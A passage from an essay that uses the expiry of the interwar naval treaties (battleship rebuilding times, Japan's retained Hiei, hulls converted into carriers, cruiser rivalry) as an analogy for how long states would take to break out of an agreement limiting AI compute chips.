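| Ship | Work began | Entered service | Months of work | Months from expiry to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiei (rebuilt) | 1936 | Early 1940 | At least 36 | About 37 |
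| North Carolina (new) | 27 October 1937 | 9 April 1941 | 41 | 51 |
| Yamato (new) | 4 November 1937 | 16 December 1941 | 49 | Nearly 60 |

The first new American battleship was ready more than six years after Japan gave notice, and the first new Japanese one after nearly seven. Nobody had to decide within weeks whether to respond, whereas B must in the chip examples.

The navies had also prepared while the treaty was in force. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired, so it must have designed them earlier. The treaty banned building such ships but not designing them. Finke expects this kind of preparation before a fixed expiry date.

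### Shipyards and old hulls

North Carolina was the first battleship the United States had built in 16 years, according to the museum that now runs the ship. Before building it, the New York Navy Yard had to lengthen and strengthen its building ways, the sloping platforms on which workers assemble a hull. American yards then sped up. The battleship Iowa, begun in June 1940, was larger than North Carolina but took 32 months to build, nine fewer. In July 1940 Congress approved expanding the fleet by about 70%.

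Japan left a treaty that allowed it three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage. By mid-1944 it had completed two new battleships, while the United States had brought ten into service. Yamato and its sister were much bigger than any American battleship, so the gap in tonnage was smaller than the gap in numbers, but still far wider than under the treaty. In the chip example, too, the better producer gained a longer lead when both sides had to start from nothing. A state that resents its share under an agreement may therefore get a smaller share without one.

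Keeping the scrapped old ships would have changed this little. Most dated from before the First World War, so by 1937 they would have been over 20 years old, the age at which the treaty allowed replacement. They would have been slow, expensive to crew and hard to modernise.

If the United States had preserved its 11 unfinished ships instead of scrapping them, however, it might have completed some well before North Carolina, though to designs that were by then about 20 years old. Japan would have known this and probably demanded a higher ratio or refused to sign. As with North Korea's two large reactors, the parties limited future strength most by stopping what was still under construction.

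### The battleship that Japan kept

The London Treaty let the United States, Britain and Japan each keep one disarmed capital ship for training. Japan chose Hiei, a battlecruiser completed in 1914. The rules required Japan to remove the ship's conning tower, most of its side armour and all boilers beyond those needed for 18 knots. Hiei could keep three of its four gun turrets, with limited ammunition. Japan promised not to use the ship for combat, but did not have to make rebuilding it impossible.

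According to the Naval Historical Center's *Hiei (Battlecruiser, Training Ship and Battleship, 1914-1942)*, the ship entered Kure Dockyard in 1936 and returned to service in early 1940. The work therefore began before the treaties expired but after Japan had announced its withdrawal. Hiei was ready 14 months before North Carolina and nearly two years before Yamato.

The reconstruction itself took only slightly less time than building North Carolina. Besides putting back the missing parts, Japan lengthened the hull, installed far more powerful engines and raised the speed to over 30 knots. The shipyard also used Hiei to try out features for Yamato. Japan could probably have restored the original ship sooner, but the result would have been a 1914 battlecruiser. The owner of old sealed chips would face a similar choice between restarting quickly with outdated hardware and spending longer on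 an upgrade.

Japan was also the only one of the three countries to return its training ship to the battle fleet. The American Wyoming and the British Iron Duke were slower, and their navies had less use for them. Allowing each country to keep one ship had therefore helped Japan most. That ship did not decide the naval balance, but it was a tenth of the fleet Japan had kept in 1922.

### Hulls turned into aircraft carriers

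The 1922 treaty let each party convert two capital ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, 6,000 tons above the usual carrier limit. The stated reason was to save money, since the navies had already paid for the hulls. The United States converted the unfinished battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted Akagi and Kaga.

Each navy also had a separate allowance for carriers, most of it unused in 1922. The American allowance was 135,000 tons, and the two conversions could take up almost half of it. Somogyi and Blanton think these rules contributed significantly to the rise of the aircraft carrier, because navies with full battleship quotas could still build carriers.

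On 7 December 1941 Akagi and Kaga were among the six carriers whose aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and Hiei was one of their escorts. Japan would have had to scrap both carriers' hulls if the treaty had not allowed it to convert them. The drafters could not easily have known that carriers would displace battleships, and they classed existing carriers as "experimental".

A carrier could not quickly be turned back into a battleship, so the conversions respected the limit on battleships. But they preserved costly hulls in a form that later proved more useful. Under a chip agreement, surplus chips might similarly move from training into permitted work that seemed harmless at the time. If running existing models later became the main way to speed up AI research, the most important chips could be ones that were never stored.

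### Less rivalry, or rivalry elsewhere

The treaty limited cruisers, the next largest warships, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, attributes this to Britain, which wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. The parties could not agree on a total, so they set no limit. In 1927 they met in Geneva to discuss the growing numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but again failed to agree. The London Treaty limited all three types in 1930.

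Japan responded to the new limits by planning 39 more warships, up to its tonnage limit, and by expanding its naval air service, which the treaties did not restrict. Somogyi and Blanton likewise find that tighter budgets and tonnage limits led navies to look for other ways to project power, especially carriers. This supports the view that scrapping shifted the rivalry to other ships and aircraft instead of ending it.

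The best evidence on the other side is what the navies had wanted to build. According to an account published by Kansas State University, the US Navy's advisory board proposed that America and Britain each build up to 1,000,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 600,000. The treaty limited the three countries to a combined 1,365,000 tons, a little over half of the 2,600,000 proposed. They would have needed more than 120 cruisers of the largest permitted size to make up the difference.

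That comparison probably overstates the treaty's effect, because Hughes thought the board's figures were too high and Congress might never have paid for such a fleet. Even so, the United States was already building 15 capital ships when he spoke, and it completed only two of them as battleships. Somogyi and Blanton stress the shift to carriers but agree that scrapping met the politicians' aim of saving money.

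The treaty seems to have cut spending on the most expensive ships for about 15 years and led the navies to put some of the effort they saved into weapons that mattered more in the next war. A chip agreement that destroyed surplus chips but allowed unlimited research into training methods could have a similar result. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also ban such research to prevent this.

### Ships and chips

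The naval powers gained a long delay without closing their shipyards, because even a working yard needed three or four years to build a battleship. A chip agreement would also have to close factories to gain a delay like that of the 1930s, because A can finish a forbidden run in 3.9 months if its factories keep running.

Chips also lose their relative value much faster than battleships did. Under the treaty, a battleship counted as fit for service for about 20 years, and Hiei was 25 when it returned to service. A chip works for only a few years, and newer chips outperform it well before it wears out.

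Finally, a navy gains strength one ship at a time. North Carolina entered service eight months before Yamato, but that lead did not give the United States command of the Pacific. In the chip examples, A needs to finish only one run, so an eight-month lead could be far more valuable.
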